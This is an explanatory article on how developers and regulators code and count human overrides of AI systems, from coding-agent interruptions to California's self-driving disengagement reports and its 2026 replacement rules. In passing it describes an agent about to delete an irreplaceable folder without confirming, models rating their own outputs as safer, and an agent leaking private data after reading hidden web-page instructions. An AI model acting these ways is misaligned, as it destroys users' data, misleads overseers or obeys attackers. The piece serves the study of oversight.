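# Developer-assigned reason codes for human overrides of AI systems

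## What is a reason code for a human override?

An override is any act by which a person stops, corrects, refuses or takes over from an AI system while it is working. A test driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car overrides it, and so does a programmer who halts an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps). Afterwards someone, often the system's own developer, usually records why by choosing a category, called a reason code, from a list. Companies and regulators add up the codes and treat the totals as evidence about how safe the system is.

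Hospitals have faced the same problem for years, because doctors often dismiss warnings from prescribing software. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) use "override reason" to mean the reason a clinician or patient gives for declining the software's recommendation. A codebook is the list of codes and the rules for choosing among them. Theirs has six domains and 28 subdomains. They want a shared codebook partly because hospitals word the same reason differently. One system offers "Inaccurate allergy" and another "Allergy is erroneous", so anyone counting reasons across the two may not notice that these are the same.

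Not every override reaches the public. A reportable event is one that the reporter must disclose under the rules, as the reporter reads them, so two reporters can apply the same rule differently. California's rules for self-driving cars, for example, covered disengagements, which are switches from autonomous to manual mode. As of September 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, limited the term to switches that followed a detected failure of the technology or that safe operation required. A driver's takeover out of caution may or may not have been reportable, depending on how the reporter read "requires".

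### From the intervention to a published rate

An override passes through six steps before it becomes part of a published figure, and somebody exercises judgement at each of them.

Developers have to detect an override before they can assign it a reason code. This is harder in a conversation with a coding agent than in a car, where a change of mode is a fairly clean signal. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7% they let it finish and then objected in writing. The override rate is therefore about one turn in twenty or about one in two, depending on whether a typed objection counts. The dataset leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's output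 entirely, so it misses some failures.

A log holds only the fields its designers chose. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user refuses an action in Claude Code, the log records the refusal and its source, such as a "No" from the user or an automatic rule, but has no field for the reason. It also omits the text of the refused command unless someone turns that option on, whereas Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, always logs prompts and tool details. Whoever codes the event later has to infer the reason from what was logged.

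Someone then decides whether to count the event. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that converts programs from one programming language to another, and reports 29 user interventions across six programs. Three of those dealt with time-outs or token limits and needed only a light restart. The count excludes four other recovery actions, such as restarting a hanging agent, because they took seconds. The paper discloses this exclusion, which is defensible, but a slightly different rule would have given a count of 33. Self-driving companies have faced the same choice, and some left out manual takeovers that they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

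The fourth step is choosing a code, and the codebook limits which distinctions that code can record. In Baumann and colleagues' codebook, "correction" applies when a user supplies missing context, points out a factual error or has changed their mind, so readers can't tell from the total number of corrections how often the agent was wrong.

Aggregation can make reasons even less precise. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude assigned reasons to interruptions and grouped them, then staff merged some related groups and edited their names. This is a reasonable way to make a table readable, though each merger removes a distinction that some readers might have needed.

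The last step is to divide the number of overrides by miles, turns or sessions. If sessions grow from 10 turns to 20 while overrides per session rise from 1 to 1.5, the rate per session rises by half, but the rate per turn falls by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%. Both figures are correct, and a company can emphasize either one. A falling rate also doesn't necessarily mean the system has improved. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that drivers may intervene less simply because they have come to trust the car.

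### Four questions in one code

Someone reading a table of reason codes probably wants to know what happened, what caused it, how bad it could have been, and who was at fault. A single code often has to cover all four.

A record of what happened includes who acted, but that does not establish the cause. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) analysed California's reports from 2014 to 2020 and found that test drivers had started more than 80% of disengagements. Errors in the car's own perception, localization and mapping, planning or control had led to more than 75% of all disengagements, so most of those started by drivers resulted from a fault in the car.

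A single incident can also have several kinds of cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the inputs) and cognitive errors, which are observable lapses in what an agent notices, understands, decides or does. Suppose an agent sends private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The malicious page is a contextual factor, the weak filtering of inputs is a system factor, and the failure to tell a planted command from a user's request is a cognitive error. The paper accepts that the line between system and context can blur, and advises analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix. This is good advice for an engineer, but it lets the publisher of a safety figure choose which cause to report.

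Severity is hard to code because a successful override prevents the harm that would have shown how serious the situation was. The coder has to estimate what would have happened without the override. Fault is only partly a factual matter, because it also depends on what the system was supposed to do and what its user could fairly expect.

The menus that doctors see mix these questions together. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, gathered the options offered at ten US sites. "Not clinically significant" is about severity, "Error in data" is about cause, "Defer to pharmacist" is about responsibility, and "Will monitor" is a promise about future care. A doctor who picks one of them leaves the other questions unanswered.

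Some codebooks instead record different aspects of an event separately. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators, puts the device problem, the findings of the investigation and the effect on the patient in separate annexes of its draft terminology (IMDRF, 2021 edition). *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how novice software engineering students oversee AI tools, codes the trigger of an intervention separately from its rationale and its type. It also has a code for "no identifiable failure", so the coder doesn't have to invent a failure.

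### One folder, four codes

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding agent to clear old files out of a project. The agent assumes a folder called "backup_old" is clutter and prepares to delete it. The user happens to be watching, presses stop and types, "Wait, not that one, we still need it." The folder holds the only copy of last year's customer records. No files were lost, so in one sense nothing went wrong.

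Four codes fit:

- **User changed requirements.** The user asked for a clear-out and then added an exception.
- **Missing context.** Nobody had told the agent what the folder held.
- **Agent error.** A competent agent would have looked inside, or asked.
- **Unsafe action.** The agent was about to do something irreversible without confirmation.

These accounts hardly conflict. The first describes what happened in the conversation, the second gives a cause, the third assigns fault and the fourth is about severity. Existing codebooks would not clearly settle the matter either. Under the *SWE-chat* codebook, the typed message would probably be a "correction". *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which studies why people step in when agents operate websites, lists stopping an agent early to avoid unrecoverable mistakes. But it classifies such stops as assistance in complex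 environments, a category for interventions that do not correct an explicit error.

Suppose the developer has logged ten overrides in 1,000 sessions. Nine already have codes: three "user changed requirements", three "missing context", two "agent error" and one "unsafe action". The developer counts only "agent error" and "unsafe action" against the agent. The other two codes are benign, meaning they do not count against the system. The folder override is the tenth.

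| Code for the folder | User changed requirements | Missing context | Agent error | Unsafe action | Counted against the agent | Unsafe actions per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User changed requirements | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Missing context | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Agent error | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 10 | 1 |
| Unsafe action | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 10 | 2 |

A benign reason code hides a safety-relevant failure. The total stays at ten whichever code the coder chooses for the folder, but the unsafe-action rate doubles if the folder goes in the last row. Coding it as "agent error" counts it against the agent but keeps the near-deletion out of the figure that a worried customer would look at first. If the developer decides that changes of requirements are not reportable, coding the folder as one removes it from the published record, which then shows six overrides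 instead of seven.

The code given to a single event affects a table of ten events much more than a table of ten thousand. But a larger table doesn't remove the problem, because whoever codes this folder's near-deletion as a change of requirements will probably code the next hundred near-deletions the same way.

### Who picks the code

Only the user who pressed stop knows what they saw and what they feared. They may know little about why the agent chose that folder, and they mostly want to get back to work. In the hospital data, Wright and colleagues counted 177 different override reasons across ten sites, with only 3 at some sites and 100 at another. In about 4% of the overrides that carried a reason, the reason could not apply to a drug interaction (one option was "Patient is NOT pregnant"). Wright and colleagues suspect that many doctors pick the top item or a random one to get past the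 screen. Doctors also have a personal interest in the record, because it may matter if a patient later alleges malpractice.

The developer's staff can see far more. They may have the full activity log, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to the system, and they can try to reconstruct the event. But they also work for the company, whose figures improve when they assign a milder code. Engineers who want to fix the agent have a reason to diagnose the problem accurately, but the code the company publishes may differ from their internal diagnosis. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders.

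An AI classifier can read every session cheaply and has no financial stake in the results, but its accuracy is a more immediate concern. In *SWE-chat*, two human coders independently gave the same label to 89% of user messages. The AI model used to label the whole dataset matched the humans' agreed labels only 67% of the time on a test set of 100. Baumann and colleagues chose it over a model that reached 74% because it was cheaper.

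A classifier can also be biased. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same actions in a fresh conversation and just after producing them. Models tended to rate actions as safer or more correct when they had just produced them. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of working from failing code and 0.5 means chance, performance fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when a model generated and judged the code in the same response. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The study tested ratings of risk and correctness, not override codes, but it still seems unwise to ask an agent in the same session why its user interrupted it. Using a fresh conversation removes much of that problem, but the classifier still isn't independent if the developer chooses the model, the instructions and the codebook.

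An outside body, such as a regulator or a university group, has less to gain than the developer from a mild code, though an auditor may want repeat business and a researcher may want a striking result. Its main handicap is that it knows less about what happened. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) built its own categories of cause from companies' free-text descriptions, because California did not require uniform terms. For some disengagements, it could not establish whether the car or the operator had acted first. An outsider who received only the words "user stopped agent, folder retained" would have the same difficulty with the deleted-folder case.

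### Ambiguity, a new codebook and miscoding

Reclassification means moving an event, or a whole kind of event, from one code to another. It can be honest, because some events support more than one reading. The two human coders in *SWE-chat* refined the codebook together until they agreed on ten practice examples, and they still differed on 10 of the next 90.

A change to the codebook, by contrast, can relabel many events at once without anyone reconsidering any of them. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, Anthropic logged certain failures of the permission prompt itself as user rejections. Later versions log them as automatic decisions. The new label looks more accurate, and the documentation discloses the change, but a customer who plotted user rejections over time could see a drop at the upgrade and wrongly conclude that users had become happier with the agent.

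Deliberate miscoding means choosing a code that the coder believes to be wrong. It is hard to establish because it depends on what the coder believed. Many cases are also borderline. For example, a coder who always takes the milder of two defensible readings records nothing false but still biases the totals toward milder codes.

Having coders with no stake in the result recode a sample of events can help distinguish honest ambiguity, a change of codebook and biased coding. If the events were ambiguous, the new codes should be harsher than the originals in some cases and milder in others. If a new codebook caused a shift in the codes, the shift should disappear once the coders apply one set of rules to old and new events. Original codes that are consistently more benign than the new ones are more worrying, although even that pattern does not show whether the first coder was lying or was biased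 without intending to deceive.

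## How did California's test companies decide which takeovers to report?

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year, until it repealed the requirement in 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports, and journalists used them to rank companies. But each company had to decide for itself which takeovers the rule covered.

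The definition in the California Code of Regulations had two parts. The first covered detected failures of the technology, and the second covered cases in which the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. For cars with no driver, the second part applied when someone had to deactivate the technology to keep the vehicle, its occupants or the public safe.

Companies could interpret the word "requires" in the regulation differently. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the test driver brakes, and the pedestrian steps back. One company might report this because a careful driver would have braked on what she knew at the time. Another might leave it out because the car would have hit nobody. A third might report it only if the car had failed to detect the pedestrian. All of these are fair readings of the text, and over a year they could give very different totals.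 When a commenter complained that it was unclear what a disengagement was, the California DMV replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) that the regulation "clearly defines" the term, and repeated the definition.

Read literally, the part of the definition about failures covers any fault that makes the car hand back control, however harmless. Waymo, which Google's self-driving project became in December 2016, counted a failure in its *Disengagement Report* (2016) only if the problem might affect safe operation. It left out many other handovers that its cars made over minor anomalies. This seems sensible, and the DMV had encouraged it by explaining that companies should not report "each common or routine disengagement", but it meant that Waymo was making a judgement about safety under both parts of the definition.

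### From thousands of switches to 13 predicted contacts

Google's first report, from December 2015, covered 14 months and 424,331 autonomous miles. Its cars went in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. Waymo later said there were many thousands of these switches a year and that the vast majority were routine. For example, a driver might take over to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the flow of traffic.

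Google reported 341 events. In 272 of them, the car detected a failure and handed over control. In the other 69, a driver took over and Google judged that safe operation had required it. *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, a Guardian article republished by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, describes how Google simulated what the car would have done without the driver in those 69 cases and predicted that it would have come into contact with something in 13 of them.

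| Events counted | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All switches to manual mode | "Many thousands" a year (5,000 assumed here for the whole period) | 85 |
| All reportable events | 341 | 1,244 |
| Failures the car detected | 272 | 1,560 |
| Takeovers that safe operation required | 69 | 6,150 |
| Takeovers in which simulation predicted contact | 13 | 32,641 |

The same cars on the same roads therefore had an event about every 85 miles or every 33,000 miles, depending on what counts as an event. The last row would overstate how far the car could have driven alone before hitting something, because it leaves out the 272 times the car detected a failure and needed a person to take over immediately.

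The 69 were only the takeovers that Google still considered necessary after reviewing them. Waymo told drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety, so they had almost certainly intervened far more often. Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson misread the number when he objected, in *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, that a test driver had "felt compelled to intervene 69 times".

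To its credit, Google also reported takeovers that were not near-crashes. In 56 of the 69 cases, the simulation predicted no contact, but the car had done something that might cause a collision elsewhere, such as misreading a traffic light or failing to yield properly to a pedestrian. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes a less strict standard, saying that Waymo disregarded takeovers where "nothing bad would have happened". The two descriptions agree only if misreading a light on an empty street counts as bad.

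### What a replay assumes

The 13 came from counterfactual replay, which means simulating what the system would have done had the person not intervened. As Waymo described it a year later, the car automatically recorded the circumstances of each takeover and flagged them for review, along with the driver's comments. Engineers then replayed the incident in a simulator they had built, which predicted how the car would have behaved without the driver and how nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would have moved. They could also create thousands of variations, with slightly different speeds, timings and angles, before deciding whether the takeover had safety significance.

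Predicting the other road users is probably the hardest part. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 22 metres from a point where a cyclist is crossing, and the driver brakes. Without the braking, the car would have reached that point in 2.2 seconds. The cyclist needs 2.5 seconds to clear the lane, because she has 10 metres to go at 4 metres per second, so the replay ends in a collision. But she may pedal harder if she sees the car coming. At 5 metres per second she clears the lane in 2 seconds, and the simulated car misses her.

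The recording can't show which version is right, because it shows how the cyclist behaved in front of a car that braked. The engineers will find fewer contacts if they assume that other people are alert and quick. Someone also has to decide whether to count a predicted contact if the car misses the cyclist in the main replay but hits her in 200 of 1,000 variations. Waymo's description contains no rule for this.

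Replay is surely a better way to judge how serious a takeover was than asking an engineer to guess, and companies have few alternatives. But outsiders could not check the result. For each event, Waymo's 2016 report listed the month, the type of road, which part of the definition applied, a short phrase for the cause and, for most detected failures, how long the driver took to respond. To repeat a replay, an outsider would also need the sensor recordings, the version of the driving software in use that day, and the simulator with its model of other road users. Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release its videos and technical data. The DMV did not require such data even for crashes, and in its 2018 statement it gave trade secrets as a reason.

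Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn the public reports into virtual test scenarios, according to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024). They found that the descriptions were very repetitive and often lacked the detail needed to recreate the situation.

An auditor would need to see a sample of the thousands of takeovers Google did not report, as well as full data on the 69 it did. If Google had wrongly dismissed a dangerous takeover as routine, it would be among the unreported ones, and such errors are the most important thing to check for.

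The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) proposed that every company report what type of incident each takeover had prevented, and whether the disengagement was safety-related or a planned test. In a letter to the department, Apple (2017) objected that the first requirement called for "speculation about future events that have not occurred". Another objection was that companies would run fewer planned tests if they had to report them, for fear that a high count would look bad. The department dropped both fields. The answers would have been speculative, as Apple said, but without them the public reports had no standard field for how serious an event might have been.

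### Nine causes, mostly of Waymo's own devising

California's rule listed some circumstances that a company should mention when explaining a disengagement: weather, road surface, construction, emergencies, and accidents or collisions. Waymo used these where they applied, but found that they rarely did, so it added its own categories. In 2016 it sorted its 124 reportable events into nine causes.

| Cause | Events | Origin of the category |
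|---|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 | Waymo |
| Unwanted maneuver of the vehicle | 30 | Waymo |
| Perception discrepancy | 20 | Waymo |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 10 | Waymo |
| Incorrect prediction of other traffic | 6 | Waymo |
| Construction zone | 2 | DMV rule |
| Emergency vehicle | 2 | DMV rule |
| Debris in the roadway | 2 | DMV rule, roughly |
| Weather conditions | 1 | DMV rule |

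Waymo's own categories covered 117 of the 124 events, or 94%. Its use of them is understandable, since the state's list was mostly about the car's surroundings and most of the problems were in the car itself. But Waymo's categories overlap. If a car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard, that is a perception discrepancy and an unwanted maneuver, and presumably a software discrepancy too. The main text of the report has no rules for choosing among them. The category "recklessly behaving road user" also assigns fault to someone outside the car, without showing whether a better system would have handled the situation.

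The rule also required companies to report whether each disengagement resulted from a planned test. Waymo answered that all 124 had occurred during planned testing. This was true because all of its driving in California was testing, but it meant that the answer could not be used to separate deliberate disengagements from unexpected ones.

Waymo's best-known claim about these figures combines two of the categories. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) announced that "safety-related disengages" had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles in a year, and called this a four-fold improvement. Almost all of the fall came from failures that the car detected, which went from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. The rate of takeovers required for safe operation fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. With 69 such takeovers in the first period and roughly 80 in the second, that change could easily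 be due to chance.

The drop in detected failures may well have been real progress. Waymo says these failures include broken connections between computers and odd sensor readings, which engineers can fix. Google had already reported an improvement within its first reporting period, from 785 miles between such failures in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 a year later, according to Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times*. But the four-fold figure doesn't separate these repairs from improvements in driving. The main text of the 2016 report also omits the number of predicted contacts, the most serious category, so readers could not compare it with the earlier 13.

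Chris Urmson, who directed Google's project, had warned when the first report came out that the rate could temporarily worsen whenever the cars moved to harder conditions. By 2021, Waymo was saying publicly that the metric had "limited value" for assessing its system or comparing it with others, according to The Robot Report. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the years when the rate looked good.

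### Apple's change of criteria

Apple first tried to change the rule. It received its testing permit on April 14, 2017, and wrote to the DMV ten days later. Apple wanted a disengagement to mean an unexpected event or failure that required the driver to take control to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. Under its proposal, companies would not have to report bugs that did not affect safe operation, takeovers at the driver's discretion, planned tests, or situations where they had trained drivers to take over, such as construction zones.

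The department disagreed about construction zones because it wanted the reports to show where the technology could not operate safely. It agreed that a planned handover, such as at the end of a test, did not need reporting. In its 2018 statement, the department did not separately respond to Apple about harmless bugs or discretionary takeovers, the cases where companies most needed guidance.

Apple changed its criteria in July 2018. The news site AppleInsider described a December 2018 letter in which Apple explained its first report to the DMV. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple counted 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements, 76,557 in all, over 24,604 miles. In July 2018 it began to flag "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a violation of the rules of the road. From then until the end of November, it reported only these, 28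 in 56,135 miles.

Apple's cars had 3.1 events per mile under the old criteria and one every 2,005 miles under the new criteria, a rate about 6,200 times lower.

Apple did not present this as an improvement in its cars, and it doesn't show one. At the old rate, the cars would have produced about 175,000 events in the later period under the old criteria. Apple might have selected the 28 events from about 175,000, or from 20,000 if the cars had become much better, and the published figures are consistent with both. Apple could have settled this by counting one month's events under both the old and new criteria. The driving had also changed, from about 1,700 miles a month to about 11,000, perhaps on different roads.

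There were good reasons for the change, though. Apple told the DMV that its system was not yet designed for all conditions, so drivers had to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, and could do so whenever they thought it necessary. The software also returned control to the driver whenever it detected an error in its own operation. Such cautious rules produce a huge number of recorded events, most of which probably involve little danger. Apple called its earlier disclosures "over-inclusive", and the public could probably have learned little from 76,557 events. If high counts bring bad publicity, they could also discourage companies from telling drivers to be careful.

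The new criteria also fit the "requires" part of the legal definition better than the old ones did. They fit the part about failures less well, since that part has no exception for failures that turn out to be harmless. They closely resemble the definition that Apple proposed in 2017 and the DMV did not adopt.

Press coverage mixed the two periods. The published rate of 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles made Apple look like the worst performer in California. The rate was about 3,100 under the old criteria and 0.5 under the new ones, so the published figure describes neither period. It is fairly close to the combined rate of about 950. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) suggested that Apple would rank much better if other companies used similar thresholds, but warned that each company decided for itself what to report.

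Such rankings mean little, as a comparison with Google's 2015 figures shows. Apple's 2,005 miles per important disengagement is more than Google's 1,244 miles per reportable event, but about a third of Google's 6,150 miles per safety takeover and a sixteenth of its 32,641 miles per predicted contact. None of Google's three categories exactly matches Apple's.

Apple probably changed its criteria too. In its letter, Apple said it expected future reports to focus on important disengagements. Yet Khan and colleagues found that Apple filed about 73% of all California's disengagement reports for 2022, or roughly 6,000 events. At one event every 2,005 miles, Apple would have had to drive 12 million miles to record that many. By comparison, *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* puts the combined mileage of all the test companies that reported crashes between 2015 and 2019 at 6.2 million. Either Apple's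 cars had become much worse or, more likely, Apple was again counting more kinds of event.

When the California DMV released the 2018 reports, it said it did not intend them for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about what the technology could do. It is unclear what other use most readers would have had for them.

### Researchers who tried to pool the causes

Even if the totals could not be compared, the explanations might still show what kinds of problem self-driving cars had. Academics have repeatedly tried to sort these explanations, but the lack of a shared codebook has made this difficult. The California DMV's form had set options for who started the disengagement and where it happened, but only a free-text box for the cause. In 2019 two motoring clubs asked the department to categorize causes so that companies would report more consistently. The department replied in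 its *Final Statement of Reasons* for that year's rule change that the form was already that specific. Khan and colleagues, studying the reports for 2022 and 2023, still found no predefined categories and large differences in how much detail companies gave.

The regulation called for plain language, with enough detail for a non-technical person to understand what had happened. Some companies fell well short of this. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* includes sample entries such as "Motion planning timed out" from Apple in 2019 and "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" from Uber in 2018, which gives two possible reasons without saying which applied.

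Companies also reused the same descriptions. Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions (about 4%) among 14,778 reports for the two years. Ward, who used a slightly larger set of reports for 2023, found 312 among 6,584 and noted that each manufacturer generally followed its own templates. Identical wording can be accurate, since cars do fail repeatedly in the same way. But a reader can't tell whether 500 identical entries describe 500 similar events or 500 different events given the same stock phrase.

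Some researchers have discarded most of the data because the descriptions are so repetitive. A study by Boggs and others, reviewed by Khan and colleagues, began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. It dropped about 147,000 from two companies because every human takeover had the same description, "operator takeover". After further exclusions, such as planned tests, it analysed 5,731, less than 4% of the total. The cause-and-effect study followed its example and excluded Apple and Uber. It also removed descriptions of causes shorter than five words, a rule that would exclude Volkswagen's "Planner not ready" and Tesla's "Follower Output Invalid". These exclusions are defensible, but they mean that the companies with the most takeovers, or the shortest explanations, had little or no influence on the published findings about why takeovers happen.

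Keeping the repeated entries raises the question of how much weight to give each one. For 2023, Khan and colleagues attributed 11% of the distinct descriptions, but 30% of all reports, to errors in predicting what other road users would do. Errors in controlling the vehicle accounted for 28% of distinct descriptions and 17% of reports. Much of that difference came from Bosch, which was new that year and wrote 45% of all the distinct descriptions, most of them citing control problems. So the leading cause of disengagements in 2023 was prediction errors if one counts reports, but control errors if one counts distinct descriptions. Counting reports seems more natural, but it gives the most weight to whichever company reports most freely, and in 2023 Apple filed almost half of them.

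Automated text analysis does not solve this problem. Ward used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, and then an algorithm that sorted the 312 descriptions into eight clusters. He named the clusters by hand after looking at their most common words. In the cluster he named "Complex Navigation Difficulties", the words "velocity", "pedal" and "pressed" occur 76 times each. "Accelerator" and "increase" occur 41 times each, and "brake" and "reduce" 35 times each, for a combined 76 uses of either pedal's name. These counts strongly suggest a stock sentence in which the driver pressed the accelerator to increase velocity or the brake to reduce it. If so, the algorithm had largely found a template. The sentence also describes only what the driver did, and Ward inferred the navigation difficulty.

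Ward's largest cluster held 54% of the reports. Within it, he attributed 1,926 disengagements, or 29% of all the reports he studied, to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan. Khan and colleagues found a similar share, 30%, for the same year. The agreement suggests that Ward and Khan's group both read the text correctly, but it is weak evidence that prediction errors caused those takeovers, because both relied on the same sentences from the same companies. Khan and colleagues describe their categories as functional insufficiencies, not actual root causes, because the descriptions did not support a stronger claim.

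Researchers in one study found the companies' 2021 descriptions ambiguous, so they also analysed more than ten hours of publicly available video of self-driving cars on the road. The broad pattern of errors was similar in both sources. In the written reports, mistakes in the car's picture of its surroundings accounted for half of the errors and faulty motion plans for another 43%. This is some reason to think the companies' descriptions were roughly right about which kinds of error were common. However, the videos were not recordings of the reported events, so the researchers could not use them to check whether a company had given the right cause for a particular takeover, or to find takeovers it had left out.

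## Why did California drop disengagement reports, and what replaced them?

On April 28, 2026, California approved new rules for self-driving cars that replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. Companies must now report malfunctions that lead a driver to take over, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic, hard braking, and police notices of traffic violations. The California DMV presented the change as a modernization of its data in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

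How often a company reports depends on its permit. A testing permit covers development, while a company needs a deployment permit to sell its cars or charge passengers for rides.

| What the company reports | Under a testing permit | Under a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| System failures that led a person to take over | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
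| Immobilized vehicles | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for cars that need no driver |
| Hard braking by the car | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks them as a priority | The same |

The testing column follows California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last version of the testing rules the department released for comment. Under that version, most testing reports begin 120 days after the effective date, which is August 26 if the rules took effect on the day they were approved. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the quarterly reports begin with the first full calendar quarter, presumably July to September 2026. Police could issue notices from July 1.

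The closest replacement for the disengagement report is the report of system failures, each of which the regulation calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing a destination. The California DMV defines the failure as "a malfunction in an automated driving system and/or other vehicle system" that stops the automated system from "reliably performing its portion" of that task "on a sustained basis". This includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". A company testing with a driver must report each time the driver took over in response to such a failure.

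### The case against the old counts

The California DMV said in its final statement that it made the change because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and the new data would reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". When companies have to report every takeover, a company that tells its drivers to intervene early will look worse than one that tells them to wait. Developers had complained about the metric for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), citing Reuters, reported that they considered it neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress.

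This is a reasonable objection to counting every takeover. But the California DMV also claimed that the old rule had "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The two-part definition in the California Code of Regulations didn't require this, and the department had originally told companies to leave out routine disengagements, in an explanation that Google quoted in 2015.

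The department's claim more accurately describes what some companies filed, such as Apple's first report. That is a reason to clarify the definition, but it doesn't show that the law required companies to report precautionary disengagements.

The claim fits an April 2025 proposal much better. In it, California DMV (2025) kept disengagement reports and greatly expanded them. Companies would have had to report any takeover that the test driver considered "appropriate", except for planned tests and takeovers at the edge of the car's permitted area. They could not have left out an event just because a simulation predicted no crash. The monthly reports would have included the software version, a primary cause from a fixed list and any secondary cause.

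The department may have confused the draft with the existing law. In February 2026, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) described the requirements the department planned to replace as "previously set forth" in section 227.56. That was the section number for disengagement reports in the draft, while the rule in force was section 227.50.

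Public comments on the draft persuaded the California DMV to abandon the expanded reports. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters wanted to report system failures instead, to avoid burdensome "overreporting" of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. This was a fair criticism of the draft, which would have counted many harmless takeovers, but a weaker argument for abolishing the existing reports, which at least in principle excluded them.

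Privacy advocates, consumer advocates and local transport agencies also attended the public hearing in June 2025, but the department cited only comments in favour when it explained this change. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes objections only to other parts of the package. Commenters thought the department was asking for too much in the safety case, a company's structured argument that its car is safe, and worried about showing confidential material to outside reviewers. The California Teamsters, a union, vowed legal action over the regulations, which also open the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

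One objection to the change is that the new reports may leave out takeovers in which nothing had broken but the car was about to do something dangerous. The old reports included some of these.

### A car that works as designed and drives badly

Suppose a test car is waiting to turn left across traffic. Its sensors correctly detect a van 60 metres away, approaching at 15 metres per second, so the van will arrive in 4 seconds. The planning software accepts any gap of at least 4 seconds, as its engineers intended. But the car needs 5 seconds to complete the turn. It starts to move, and the test driver brakes.

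This takeover was clearly reportable under the old rule because safe operation required the driver to act. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a malfunction caused it.

The words "malfunction" and "degraded" both imply a comparison with how the system normally works, which suggests that they don't cover a system behaving as it normally does. The regulation also separates the two kinds of danger elsewhere, by requiring a safety case to cover both "functional safety", which in car engineering concerns hazards from malfunctions, and "safety of the intended function", which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough.

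A company could instead call its gap rule a software fault, since a car that misjudges gaps can't reliably perform the driving task. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) also lists "actions of other road users" as a cause, which would be odd for a malfunction in the narrow sense. Still, the narrower reading seems more likely to be right, and a company could leave the left turn out in good faith.

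If the engineers had meant to set the minimum gap at 6 seconds and someone typed 4, the car would behave in exactly the same way and the van would be just as close, but the takeover would be much more clearly reportable because the software would have a bug. Whether the takeover is reportable therefore depends on what the engineers intended. Their intent is even harder to establish for driving software that learns from examples, because there may be no written rule to compare its behaviour with.

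The change also makes the company's decision harder to check. Someone who watched a video of the left turn could form an opinion on whether the driver needed to brake, but to decide whether the software malfunctioned, they would need its logs and a description of its intended behavior, which usually only the company has.

The three versions of the rule treat some common takeovers very differently:

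| Takeover | Old rule | April 2025 draft | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A main sensor fails | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| The car turns into too small a gap, as designed | Reportable | Reportable | Probably not |
| The driver feels uneasy near a school, but the car is working normally | Only if safe operation "required" it | Reportable | Not reportable |
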